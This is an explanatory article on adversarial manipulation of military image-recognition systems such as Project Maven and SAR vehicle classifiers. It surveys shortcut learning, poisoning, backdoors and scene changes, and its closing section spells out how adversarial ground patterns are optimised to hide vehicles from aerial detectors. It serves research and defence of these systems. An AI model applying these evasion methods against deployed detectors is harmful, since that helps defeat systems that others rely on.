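# Adversarial Manipulation of Military Image Recognition

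## What do military image-recognition systems do, and where can an adversary interfere?

Military image recognition uses machine-learning models to find and identify vehicles, aircraft, ships and buildings in images from satellites, drones and aircraft. Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make such a model err, either by changing what the sensor picks up or by corrupting the images the model learns from. The wider field is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

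An army might use image recognition to find its opponent's supply trucks. Every morning a satellite photographs several thousand square kilometres of the opponent's territory, more than the army's analysts could examine at full magnification before the next morning's images arrive. A model therefore goes over the images first and marks each likely truck. An analyst then looks at the marked spots, discards the obvious mistakes and reports the rest.

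### From collection to review

Months or years before that analyst sees an image on the screen, a developer collects images to train the model. Some come from the army's own sensors and some from commercial suppliers. An opponent who controls the places shown in these images decides what stands there, and so has some influence over the training images before the developer receives them.

Next, people label the images by drawing a box round each truck and naming it. Contractors do much of this work. In November 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, gave one company a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. A labeller who deliberately misnames trucks, or an intruder who adds images to the collection, changes what the model will learn.

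In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until that output matches the labels as closely as possible. Developers usually start with a model that somebody else has trained on a large general collection of images. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of their own, here images of military vehicles. This reduces the labelled data they need, but it also brings in whatever the original supplier put into the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that growing reliance on pretrained models makes organisations more vulnerable, because an attacker can plant hidden functions in a component before the buyer receives it.

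After deployment, the model processes new, unlabeled images. An adversary can interfere at this stage without access to any computer. It can move objects, cover them, paint them or build around them, and the satellite images sent to the model will show the changes. An adversary who had broken into the data link or the image store could also alter the image files.

The analyst who reviews the model's output can catch false detections more easily than missed objects. A false detection appears as a box on the screen, and the analyst can reject it. To find a truck the model missed, however, the analyst has to search the full image, and the army adopted the model to spare analysts that search.

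### Project Maven

The best-known system is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme to label drone imagery. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir built a command-and-control platform, the Maven Smart System, that takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence. Vision models trained on millions of labelled images detect and classify objects. On the operator's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The platform has since expanded beyond imagery into logistics, force readiness and budgeting data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron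 Stanley*, a report on a speech by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. He also ordered its oversight to move from NGA to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). On 22 September Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, as the United States fought Iran. Tom's Hardware had put "active users" at just over 20,000 in the spring, so the counts probably measure different things. Harper mentioned the program-of-record status only as an order, eight days before the deadline. In November Harper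 (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, reported that the US Coast Guard also intends to adopt the platform.

Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. It is harder to establish how much attention each approval gets. At a conference covered by Harper, Stanley said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Tom's Hardware repeats claims that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and that an Army corps used roughly 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. These figures don't measure how well the vision models recognise objects, because the platform also draws on signals, location data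 and written reports.

NGA also buys unclassified image analysis from commercial firms under a set of contracts called Luno. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* reports that Sandra Auchter, the agency's head of commercial operations, said 85 to 90 percent of the Luno contracts awarded so far use some form of AI. Each supplier may bring in models and training data that NGA did not help create.

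### How a model finds a truck

A classifier gives one label, such as "truck", "tank" or "empty field", to a whole image or to a crop from a larger one. A detector finds the objects in a large image, draws a rectangle (the bounding box) around each, and labels each box. The army in the example needs a detector because it doesn't know where to look. Many published experiments, especially on radar, use classifiers on crops that already have a vehicle in the middle. These experiments don't test an attack against the search step, so an attack that succeeds in them may not work on a detector.

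A detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards any box that scores below a threshold set by the operator. With the threshold at 0.5, a box that scores 0.62 reaches the analyst and one that scores 0.45 does not. A lower threshold catches more trucks but also lets through more sheds and boulders mistaken for trucks. An adversary can therefore hide a truck by lowering its score just enough to fall below the threshold, for example from 0.62 to 0.45. A high score does not prove that a detection is correct, either. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on models for satellite and aerial images, reports that altered images can fool most leading networks with very high confidence.

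The images come in two main kinds. Electro-optical imagery comes from cameras working in visible or near-visible light, and it needs daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radar pulses from a moving sensor and combines the echoes into an image, so it works at night and through cloud. Brightness in a SAR image records how strongly each patch of ground reflects the pulse back to the sensor, not its colour. Metal surfaces that meet at right angles reflect strongly and appear as bright points, while calm water and smooth tarmac reflect the pulse away and look black. Radar engineers use the term "clutter" for everything in the image except the target. Because the two sensors measure different properties, a painted pattern that misleads a camera-based model may have no effect on a radar-based one.

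Vehicles are hard to recognize from above, mainly because they appear so small. In a sharp commercial satellite image, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide measures about 27 pixels by 8, or about 220 pixels in total. It fills about 5 percent of a 64 by 64 pixel crop. In free public imagery at 10 metres per pixel, the same truck covers a fifth of one pixel, and no model can identify it. Its appearance also varies more than in street photographs, which nearly always show trucks upright. From overhead, a truck can point in any direction, the satellite often views it from one side, and its shadow moves with the sun. In SAR images, even a modest turn of the vehicle can rearrange its bright points. Because the image contains so little information about the truck itself, a model may learn to rely on a shortcut, a cue such as a nearby track that predicts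 the label in the training data but isn't part of the truck.

The adversary faces these difficulties too. Xu and colleagues credit earlier researchers with identifying two obstacles to physical attacks on overhead imagery: viewpoint geometry and change over time. For example, a pattern that works from one angle in June must still work from a different angle in November.

### Evasion and poisoning

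Attacks on a model differ mainly in when they happen. Evasion misleads a trained model by changing what it is shown, while poisoning corrupts a model during training by altering the images or labels it learns from.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Write x for an image, y for its correct label and θ for the model's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the correct one, and training looks for the θ that keeps it small across the training set. In evasion the adversary leaves θ alone and changes x. The textbook version, which Xu and colleagues set out, looks for an alteration δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

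maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice. An adversary who knows θ can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, shift each pixel slightly in that direction, and repeat.

An adversary on the ground cannot adjust individual pixels in a satellite image, so physical evasion is limited to changes that people can build, park or paint, though these can be plainly visible. In scene manipulation, the changes must also leave the target untouched. If the target is a truck, for example, the adversary alters only its surroundings.

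In poisoning, the adversary alters part of the training set, so training produces a different θ and the model can err on images that nobody has touched. A backdoor is an association planted in training that has no effect until a chosen element appears in front of the sensor, so the adversary must control both training data and later inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require both. A manipulated scene misleads the model only where somebody has built it, but if the adversary can alter the data before training, the poisoned model has the fault everywhere the army uses it.

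### Goals, knowledge and access

An adversary may want a missed target, a false alarm or a wrong label. An army hiding its launchers wants the detector to miss them. An army with a few decoys wants the detector to mark them as launchers, so that its enemy wastes missiles and analysts' time on them. A wrong label can hide a real target or create a false one. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a well-known early network labels an aerial image of an airplane "runway" with high confidence after an attack, so someone using the labels to count aircraft would miss that airplane. Researchers call an attack targeted when the adversary wants one particular wrong answer and non-targeted when any wrong answer will do.

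Vassilev and colleagues call all of these integrity violations, in which the system runs normally but gives answers that suit the attacker. They distinguish these from availability attacks, which stop a system from giving timely service, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data. An adversary could use what a privacy attack reveals about the model to prepare an evasion.

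Attacks differ in how much the adversary knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Vassilev and colleagues defend this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the adversary cannot see inside the model, but in both their taxonomy and the survey by Xu and colleagues, the adversary can still submit images and see the model's answers. An army facing a classified system would often be unable to do even that. In a grey-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

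An adversary without access to the target model can still build a substitute, design an attack against it and hope that the attack transfers to the target. Xu and colleagues report that images altered to fool one older, shallow network also lowered the performance of deeper ones by varying amounts, though deep networks resisted better. They also cite a finding that attacks transfer more readily between SAR models than between models for optical images. If that holds generally, keeping the model secret protects a radar system less than it protects a camera-based one.

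An adversary can have digital or physical access. With digital access, it edits the image file. Most laboratory attacks work this way because it is easy and precise. With physical access, it changes the objects being photographed or their surroundings, and the change must still work despite weather, distance and sensor blur. A successful digital attack therefore shows a weakness in the model, but not whether anyone could exploit it from the ground. An opponent who parks trucks on its own land controls part of what appears in a deployed model's images and perhaps a little of a future model's training data, but not the labels. Poisoning training data without controlling the labels is called clean-label poisoning.

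### How researchers measure success

Four measures recur in the experiments.

- Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. A classifier that names 940 of 1,000 crops correctly has an accuracy of 94 percent. The figure misleads when targets are rare: if 990 of the crops are empty, a model that always answers "empty" scores 99 percent and finds nothing.
- F1 combines precision (the share of the model's finds that are right) and recall (the share of real targets that it finds), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If an image holds 10 trucks and a detector draws 12 boxes, 8 of them right, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73.
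- Mean average precision, or mAP, scores a detector across all confidence thresholds. For one class, the evaluator ranks the boxes by confidence and averages the precision at each real target. With two trucks in the image and three boxes ranked right, wrong, right, that gives (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. The mean over all classes is the mAP. A box counts as right only if it overlaps the true one sufficiently, often by half of the area that the two cover together.
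- Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model makes the error that the adversary wanted. If a detector finds 50 trucks, and misses 30 of them once somebody has changed their surroundings, the rate is 60 percent.

The attack success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If the same experiment had included 50 more trucks that the detector missed even without the attack, an experimenter who counted those as successes would report a rate of 80 percent. No fixed rule converts a fall in mAP into a success rate, because mAP reflects false and badly placed boxes as well as missed trucks.

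## Why does a model learn a target's surroundings along with the target?

Training reduces a loss that depends only on how well the model's answers match the labels. If most trucks in the training images stand near roads, a model that relies on roads will get many labels right, even if it hasn't learned what a truck looks like. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut works on new images as long as trucks and roads keep appearing together, so the model can score high on accuracy, F1 or mAP, and a test set from the same collection will not reveal the problem.

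### What a road adds to the evidence

An invented example shows how much a road can matter. Roads appear in 95 percent of the crops that show a truck and 20 percent of those that show something else. The two kinds of crop are equally common, so the starting odds of a truck are 1 to 1. The model then processes a crop of an object whose shape and brightness are eight times as common among trucks as among other things. Based on the object's appearance alone, the odds that it is a truck are 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.

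The road changes those odds. A crop with a truck is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely as any other crop to contain a road, and 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 times as likely to lack one. Multiplying gives:

- with a road: 8 × 4.75 = 38 to 1, or 97 percent
- without a road: 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5 to 1, or 33 percent

The truck is the same in both cases, but with the threshold at 0.5, only the one on the road is reported to the analyst. The road also produces false alarms. A shed beside a road would reach odds of 1.6 to 1, or 61 percent, of being a truck, even if its appearance counted 3 to 1 against it.

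Training keeps the road as a cue because it lowers the average loss both on trucks of the kind in the example and on objects that look just as much like trucks but aren't. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. A model that goes by appearance alone has a loss of 0.118 on each truck. A model that also uses roads has a loss of 0.026 on the 95 percent of trucks that have a road nearby and 1.10 on the 5 percent that don't, which averages 0.080. It misses that 5 percent, which it would have found by appearance alone. On the lookalikes, using roads lowers the average loss from 2.20 to 1.06.

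Networks don't necessarily combine cues this way. The multiplication assumes that roads and appearance are independent within each class, and a network stores no table of odds. It might use the road only when the vehicle is blurred, or merge the edge of the road and the side of the truck into one feature that responds only when both are present. Nobody can therefore work out from the training images exactly how much a missing road will affect recognition. The direction of the effect is easier to predict, which makes deliberate changes to a scene worth an adversary's effort.

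### When the surroundings help

Using a target's surroundings to identify it isn't necessarily a mistake. People do the same with blurred images, and when a vehicle is only a few pixels wide, its surroundings may hold much of the available information.

Heitz and Koller (2008), in *Learning Spatial Context*, built this idea into a detector. Their method grouped image regions by appearance and by position relative to possible objects, without using labels such as "road" or "grass", and then used the groups to improve the detections. They reported significant improvements over the leading detectors of the time at finding cars in satellite images.

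A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later measured how much a car's surroundings help a network recognise it. In *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (2016), Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues presented Cars Overhead With Context, a collection of 32,716 cars from aerial images of six places in Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the United States. Each patch for the classifier had a possible car in the centre and a wide margin of surroundings. The team trained the same network several times, masking a different width of margin each time. Accuracy rose as more of the surroundings were visible, up to a square of 192 by 192 pixels (about 29 metres on a side), and then fell slightly. Mundhenk and colleagues suggest that objects too far from the car may be misleading.

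The gain was small, since the classifier did well even with little context. The team concluded that surroundings might matter only in the 1 or 2 percent of cases where something hides much of the car or visibility is poor. The image resolution probably helped keep that figure low. At 15 centimetres per pixel, a car is 24 to 48 pixels long, so the car itself provides plenty of information. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, it would cover a quarter as many pixels, and the surroundings would presumably matter more.

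The other feature is the choice of the 58,247 negative examples. The team picked many of them by hand, such as boats, trailers, bushes and air-conditioning units, because they resembled cars. Many negative patches also had real cars outside the central area, so car parks and streets appeared under both labels and were weaker shortcuts. A version of the model trained without any images from Utah still classified 98.89 percent of the Utah patches correctly, against 99.14 percent on the full test set for the version trained on all six image sets. Context learned in one place can evidently be harmless in another if people collect the data this carefully.

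### The network that learned the weather

The most famous example of such a shortcut is probably fictional. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the army trained an early neural network to find tanks partly hidden among trees. The network sorted the first photographs perfectly, including some that the researchers had kept out of training, but failed on a new set. Somebody then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

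The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story told up to 2017 and reports that none leads back to a document describing the experiment. The versions differ in nearly every detail. In some, the network separates American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood cut-outs. The cue is the weather in some versions, the time of day in others, and in one a difference in how the laboratory developed two rolls of film. Jeff Kaufman, who searched separately for the story's source for *Detecting Tanks*, considered a widely reused image collection but dropped it because the story had already appeared in print in 1992. The Dreyfus brothers called the story a "legend" in that 1992 text, though Hubert Dreyfus left the word out of a book he published the same year.

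The essay proposes an origin for the story. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the electronics firm Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that he had heard a talk on such a network in Los Angeles at about that time, and had suggested from the audience that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin did not claim that anyone confirmed this. Kanal remembered the project as a success that the army promptly classified, and his group's image processing removed overall brightness before recognition. On this account, people turned Fredkin's reasonable question into a finding as they retold it. The reconstruction is plausible, but it relies on two men's memories and on the assumption that the talk was about Kanal's project, which nobody can now check.

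A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, comes from a real experiment. According to the essay, the researchers trained that classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

The essay also argues that modern networks are unlikely to fail in the way the story describes, because developers routinely brighten, darken and crop training images at random. It acknowledges that some image collections are biased but considers the effects modest. In one comparison it cites, moving a classifier from one public image collection to another reduced but did not destroy its accuracy on cars, which fell from 57 to 36 percent. Results from military radar images are less reassuring.

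### Twenty years of warnings from radar

Researchers have long tested radar recognition mainly on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of images that the US Air Force's research laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It shows ten types of military vehicle, including tanks, personnel carriers and a bulldozer, each centred in a small cropped image. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 percent right.

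The vehicles in MSTAR stood on flat grassland, and each type had much the same ground around it in the training and test images. At a 2004 symposium, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by exploiting this shared clutter. According to Shaya's review of later work, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), they warned against expecting the same results in the field.

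Later researchers tested how much networks rely on clutter. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it got more than 40 percent right, where guessing would give 10 percent. In the same year Heiligers and Huizing made heat maps of the pixels that influenced a network with 97.6 percent accuracy, and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Belloni and colleagues (2021) masked regions of the test images given to a trained network. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent when they masked the clutter, and to 27 percent when they masked the vehicle.

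Belloni and colleagues' network had not been trained on images of vehicles on a blank field, so part of its drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar images rather than the loss of information. Geng and colleagues avoided blank areas by putting other clutter behind the vehicles in the test images, and accuracy still dropped to between 50 and 60 percent.

### Dividing the credit between vehicle, shadow and ground

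Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tried to put a number on each region's contribution. (ATR stands for automatic target recognition.) They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The members here are three regions of the image: the target (T), its radar shadow (S) and the clutter (C). Let v(T, S) be the network's score for the correct class when the target and shadow remain and weak random noise replaces the clutter. The clutter's contribution is the average amount that it adds to the score, over every order in which the regions could join:

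φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C, T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C, S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C, T, S) − v(T, S)]

The clutter's share is the absolute value of its contribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of all three contributions. Across eight networks, this share ranged from 27 to 50 percent, and in the four largest it exceeded the vehicle's share. The network with the highest MSTAR test accuracy, a version of ConvNeXt, also had the largest clutter share, at 50 percent compared with 27 percent for the vehicle.

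Li and colleagues also looked for the cause by comparing the average brightness of each vehicle with that of the ground around it, a measure called the signal-to-clutter ratio. The ratio differed between vehicle types, but for each type it was about the same in the training and test images. The height, density and water content of grass affect how strongly it reflects radar, so places that look alike to a person can look different on radar. The grass is connected with the vehicle type only through where each vehicle was parked.

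The clutter's share fell when the team randomly rescaled the clutter in each image so that every vehicle, whatever its type, was about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as its surroundings. This supports the explanation that the ratio was a shortcut. The larger networks still used clutter, which the team attributes to texture, because rescaling changes the ground's brightness but not its pattern. Evening out one property of the background may therefore just lead a large network to rely on another.

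The shares are approximate because they depend on what replaces a missing region, and because the outlines separating vehicle from ground come from computer models that do not always match the radar image. Some of what is counted as clutter may be the edge of a vehicle. Even so, inaccurate outlines are unlikely to explain a clutter share of more than a quarter in every network.

### What happens on new ground

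MSTAR is old and small, and all its vehicles stood on similar grass. A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, might have solved this problem. It contains 40 models of civilian vehicle, from cars to trucks and buses, in five kinds of scene and at four viewing angles. Its creators presented this variety as an improvement on MSTAR's single grass field. Shaya tested both datasets with a ConvNeXt network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

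Shaya trained separate networks on different versions of the same images and tested each network on images treated in the same way. One version showed the full image. Another blanked out a square around the vehicle, leaving only the background, and a third blanked out everything outside that square. For ATRNet-STAR, where the vehicle isn't always in the centre, a further version showed only the outline of the blank square, with no radar image. This mask-only control tested whether a network could predict the vehicle's class from its position. Shaya ran each experiment three times from different random starting points (seeds) and averaged the results.

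| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask only | not run | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

When a square of 96 by 96 pixels was blanked out of MSTAR images, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide at the edge, the network still identified the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3 percent of cases. It seems to have relied mostly on the ground around the vehicle. Part of the vehicle's shadow may have extended beyond the square, and Heiligers and Huizing got 77 percent from shadows alone. But blanking out a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels, which would have left more of any shadow visible, gave almost the same result, 74.9 percent.

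The 63.3 percent on ATRNet-STAR shows that several scenes are not enough to remove the shortcut. The mask-only control scored 5.2 percent, so the vehicle's position explains little of that result. The dataset's creators split the images at random into training and test sets, which may explain more. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so almost the same patch of ground may have appeared in both sets.

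These figures measure how much the background reveals about the vehicle, but they do not prove that a network which can see both will use the background. The tests on new scenes come closer to showing whether it does. The networks trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, and Shaya then tested them on images from a factory, a city and woodland. With full images, accuracy was 96.8 percent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the new ones. The background lowered accuracy in the new scenes, where a network trained and tested on only the square around the vehicle reached 30.8 percent. Without the background, accuracy rose by about 9 points in the factory, 8 in the city and 4 in woodland.

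The distant background explains only part of the drop in accuracy. The network that saw only the vehicle also did badly on new ground, where its accuracy fell from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. Either something besides the distant background must have changed, or the square around the vehicle let too much ground through. The square measured 80 by 80 pixels and the typical vehicle's bounding box 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of what this network saw lay outside the box. A tighter mask might have raised the accuracy further, or it might have cut off shadows that help identify the vehicle. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

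Shaya also found a shortcut based on viewing angle. In one test, the network trained on 30 vehicle types seen from both 15 and 60 degrees above, and on ten types seen only from 15. It then had to name the ten types from 60 degrees. It got 9.0 percent right and assigned 89.5 percent of the images to the other 30 types, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing. When it had trained on no images from 60 degrees, it got 22.4 percent right. The network had apparently learned to treat the steep view itself as evidence for the vehicles it had already seen from that angle. An army that trains a network on steep-angle images of most vehicles, but not of a new launcher, could therefore recognise the launcher from that angle less often than if it had used no steep-angle images.

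Several things limit how far these results apply to a fielded system. The paper is a preprint by a single author, although Shaya has made the code public. The military vehicles all stood on grass, and Shaya tested a change of scene only with civilian vehicles. Each image was cropped to one vehicle, so the tests leave out the step of finding vehicles in a wider scene. The shortcuts also partly reflect how people collect such data. A team that borrows a vehicle, parks it and photographs it from all sides links it to one piece of ground. Vehicles photographed during military operations move about, which would weaken that link, but they may keep to roads, depots and treelines, which would create new links.

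### Pretraining on radar images

ConvNeXt was pretrained on photographs before it was trained on radar images. A model pretrained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle. SARATR-X is one such foundation model, the term for a pretrained model meant for many tasks. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the model fill them in, a method that needs no labels.

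Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X. On full images it matched ConvNeXt, scoring 99.1 percent on MSTAR and 91.3 percent on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR, against 73.3 for ConvNeXt, and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, against 63.3. SARATR-X did better with every seed. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a great deal about terrain, since terrain covers most of each image.

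On new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent with full images and 26.1 percent with the vehicle alone, so radar pretraining had clearly not removed the shortcut. Shaya's conclusion that pretraining made the problem worse is less certain. SARATR-X's higher score on empty backgrounds shows that it can extract more from the ground when the image contains nothing else. Hiding the background on new scenes helped the two models almost equally, adding about 9 points for SARATR-X and 8 for ConvNeXt. Shaya also tried only one way of fine-tuning SARATR-X and had to enlarge the images to fit the model. In the official results for ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X scored slightly higher than ConvNeXt on new scenes, so their ranking depends on the training method.

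### What it costs to hide the background

If the background misleads a model, a developer could remove it from the images. In familiar scenes, this seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Shaya's network lost 0.6 points on MSTAR and 3.5 on ATRNet-STAR when given only the square around the vehicle. Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2 percent accuracy for vehicles alone, compared with 97.6 percent for full images.

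Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, report a significant benefit from removing the background, whereas Shaya found a small loss. They trained two older networks on MSTAR images in which only a central square remained visible, and accuracy fell steadily as they enlarged the square from 40 to 128 pixels. They conclude that background cannot help recognition, but that goes too far for MSTAR, where a network can identify most of the vehicles from the background alone. Their networks and the size of their smallest square differ from Shaya's, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

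On ATRNet-STAR, hiding the background lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on familiar ground and raised it by 8 on new ground. An army that expects its opponent to choose the ground would probably accept that exchange, although 30.8 percent would still be far too low to rely on. The loss may be larger for small vehicles in satellite photographs, where the surroundings supply more of the information, but none of these experiments tested that. Masking would also be harder in practice, because Shaya and Dong and colleagues already knew where the vehicle was, whereas a detector has to search the whole scene, including the background, before the vehicle can be isolated. Some training methods try to weaken the background's influence without removing it, which would avoid that problem.

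## How can a changed scene make a model miss or misname a target?

If a model relies on the ground around a truck to recognize it, an opponent can try to exploit this without altering the truck. The opponent might park the truck where trucks rarely appear in the model's training images, or remove or add things that usually accompany trucks, such as a road or a row of trailers. The opponent might also lay a computer-designed pattern beside the truck to lower the model's score.

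To exploit a model's reliance on the background, an opponent has to know which change to make, be able to make it on the ground, and cause an error that helps them.

### Moving the target to unfamiliar ground

The simplest way to change a scene is to move the target, which needs no computing. An army whose trucks usually appear on roads could park them in orchards, hoping that the enemy's model was trained on few images of trucks among trees. Shaya's radar results suggest that this could work, because accuracy fell sharply in new scenes without any attack. The background may have caused only part of that drop, but an army doesn't need to know how much to try the tactic.

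The army does need to know which surroundings are new to the model. In an invented example, a detector finds 90 percent of trucks on roads, 85 percent in farmyards, 80 percent in quarries and 40 percent in orchards. An army that knew these rates would choose orchards, and the detector would miss 60 percent of its trucks instead of 10. If the army picked one of the three alternatives to roads at random, the detector would miss 32 percent on average. That is still a gain, but farmyards and quarries would barely help, and the army might never learn how well it had chosen because it doesn't see the model's output. The detector's owner can also add orchard images to the training set once its analysts notice trucks there.

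The army also has little control over the error. Shaya's network had to give every image one of 40 vehicle names, so on new ground it could misname a vehicle but could not indicate that no vehicle was present. If a detector labels a truck as a bus, a box still appears on the analyst's screen. Shaya's tests don't show whether a detector would miss the truck altogether.

*ObjectCompose* (2024) describes a method for testing models on changed backgrounds, which keeps the object and replaces its surroundings using an image generator. The experimenter can describe the new background in words or adjust the generator's internal variables directly. Describing an orchard in words resembles the army's guess. Adjusting the variables could let the experimenter search for the background that a particular model handles worst, but this would require access to that model, and the resulting scene might be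 impossible to build.

### Changing what stands beside the target

Adding or removing a companion object gives the adversary more control over the error. In the invented odds example, a truck without a road fell below the detection threshold, while a road raised a shed above it. An army could remove companion objects to hide a real target, or place them near a decoy to cause a false alarm. The choice of companion might also influence the label. If a model has learned that missile launchers stand near loading cranes, a crane beside a wooden mock-up counts as evidence for "launcher" rather than "truck".

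An army trying to hide a target this way has to know which parts of the surroundings the model associates with it. The army knows how its own units deploy, and its enemy may have trained the model on images of those deployments. But if the enemy used images of a captured launcher parked at a test range, the model may have learned to associate the launcher with the range's grass instead, and removing the crane that usually accompanies it would achieve nothing. Some surroundings are also hard to do without, since a launcher may need the crane to reload and heavy trucks need roads.

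The radar experiments do not show how well this would work, because the researchers masked or replaced whole backgrounds rather than removing a single object such as a crane. A direct test would be to photograph the same vehicle from the same position with and without the object usually found near it, changing nothing else.

### Computing a pattern for the ground

A detector's score for a truck depends partly on pixels outside the truck. An adversary who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes to those pixels would lower the score, without guessing what the model learned about roads or cranes. The resulting pattern need not resemble anything in the training images. It could work even on a model that never learned to use roads as a shortcut, so its success doesn't prove that the model had learned one.

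Researchers first combine the scene and the pattern into one image. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, write this as:

x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ P

Here x is the original photograph, P is the pattern and x* is the combined image. The mask M is a grid of 1s and 0s the same size as the photograph, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The combined image shows the pattern where M is 1 and the original scene where M is 0. If M is 0 over the whole target, the method cannot alter the target. Unlike in the textbook attack, the pattern's pixels can change as much as necessary, but only where M is 1.

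The computer then adjusts the pattern to make the detector's scores as low as possible. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used this objective:

minimise L(P) = max(S) + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P)

- S is the set of objectness scores that the detector gives to all its boxes in the combined image. Objectness measures the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, whatever its label. The term max(S) is the highest of these scores. If three cars score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the computer works on the 0.95 until it falls below 0.90, then turns to whichever score is now highest. Once the highest score is below the threshold, the detector reports nothing.
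- NPS is the non-printability score. For each pixel of the pattern, it measures the distance between that pixel's colour and the nearest colour that a printer can produce, and then adds up the distances. A pattern made only of printable colours scores zero.
- TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences in colour between neighbouring pixels. A flat colour scores zero and fine speckle scores high. Penalising it favours larger, smoother shapes, which a camera can pick up more easily.
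- α and β are weights that set how much attack strength the computer should give up for printable colours and smoothness.

The pattern starts as random colours. The computer pastes it into hundreds of photographs of the chosen scene, each time with small random changes in size, rotation, brightness and contrast. It runs the detector, calculates L, shifts the colours to reduce L, and repeats. The random changes are made so that the pattern works in more than one position and light.

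Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested how the strength of the smoothness penalty changes the effect of a pattern around a car. With no penalty, the pattern lowered objectness by 33 percent on average. The reduction rose to about 80 percent with a moderate penalty, but fell to 47 percent with a very heavy one, which made the pattern almost a single colour.

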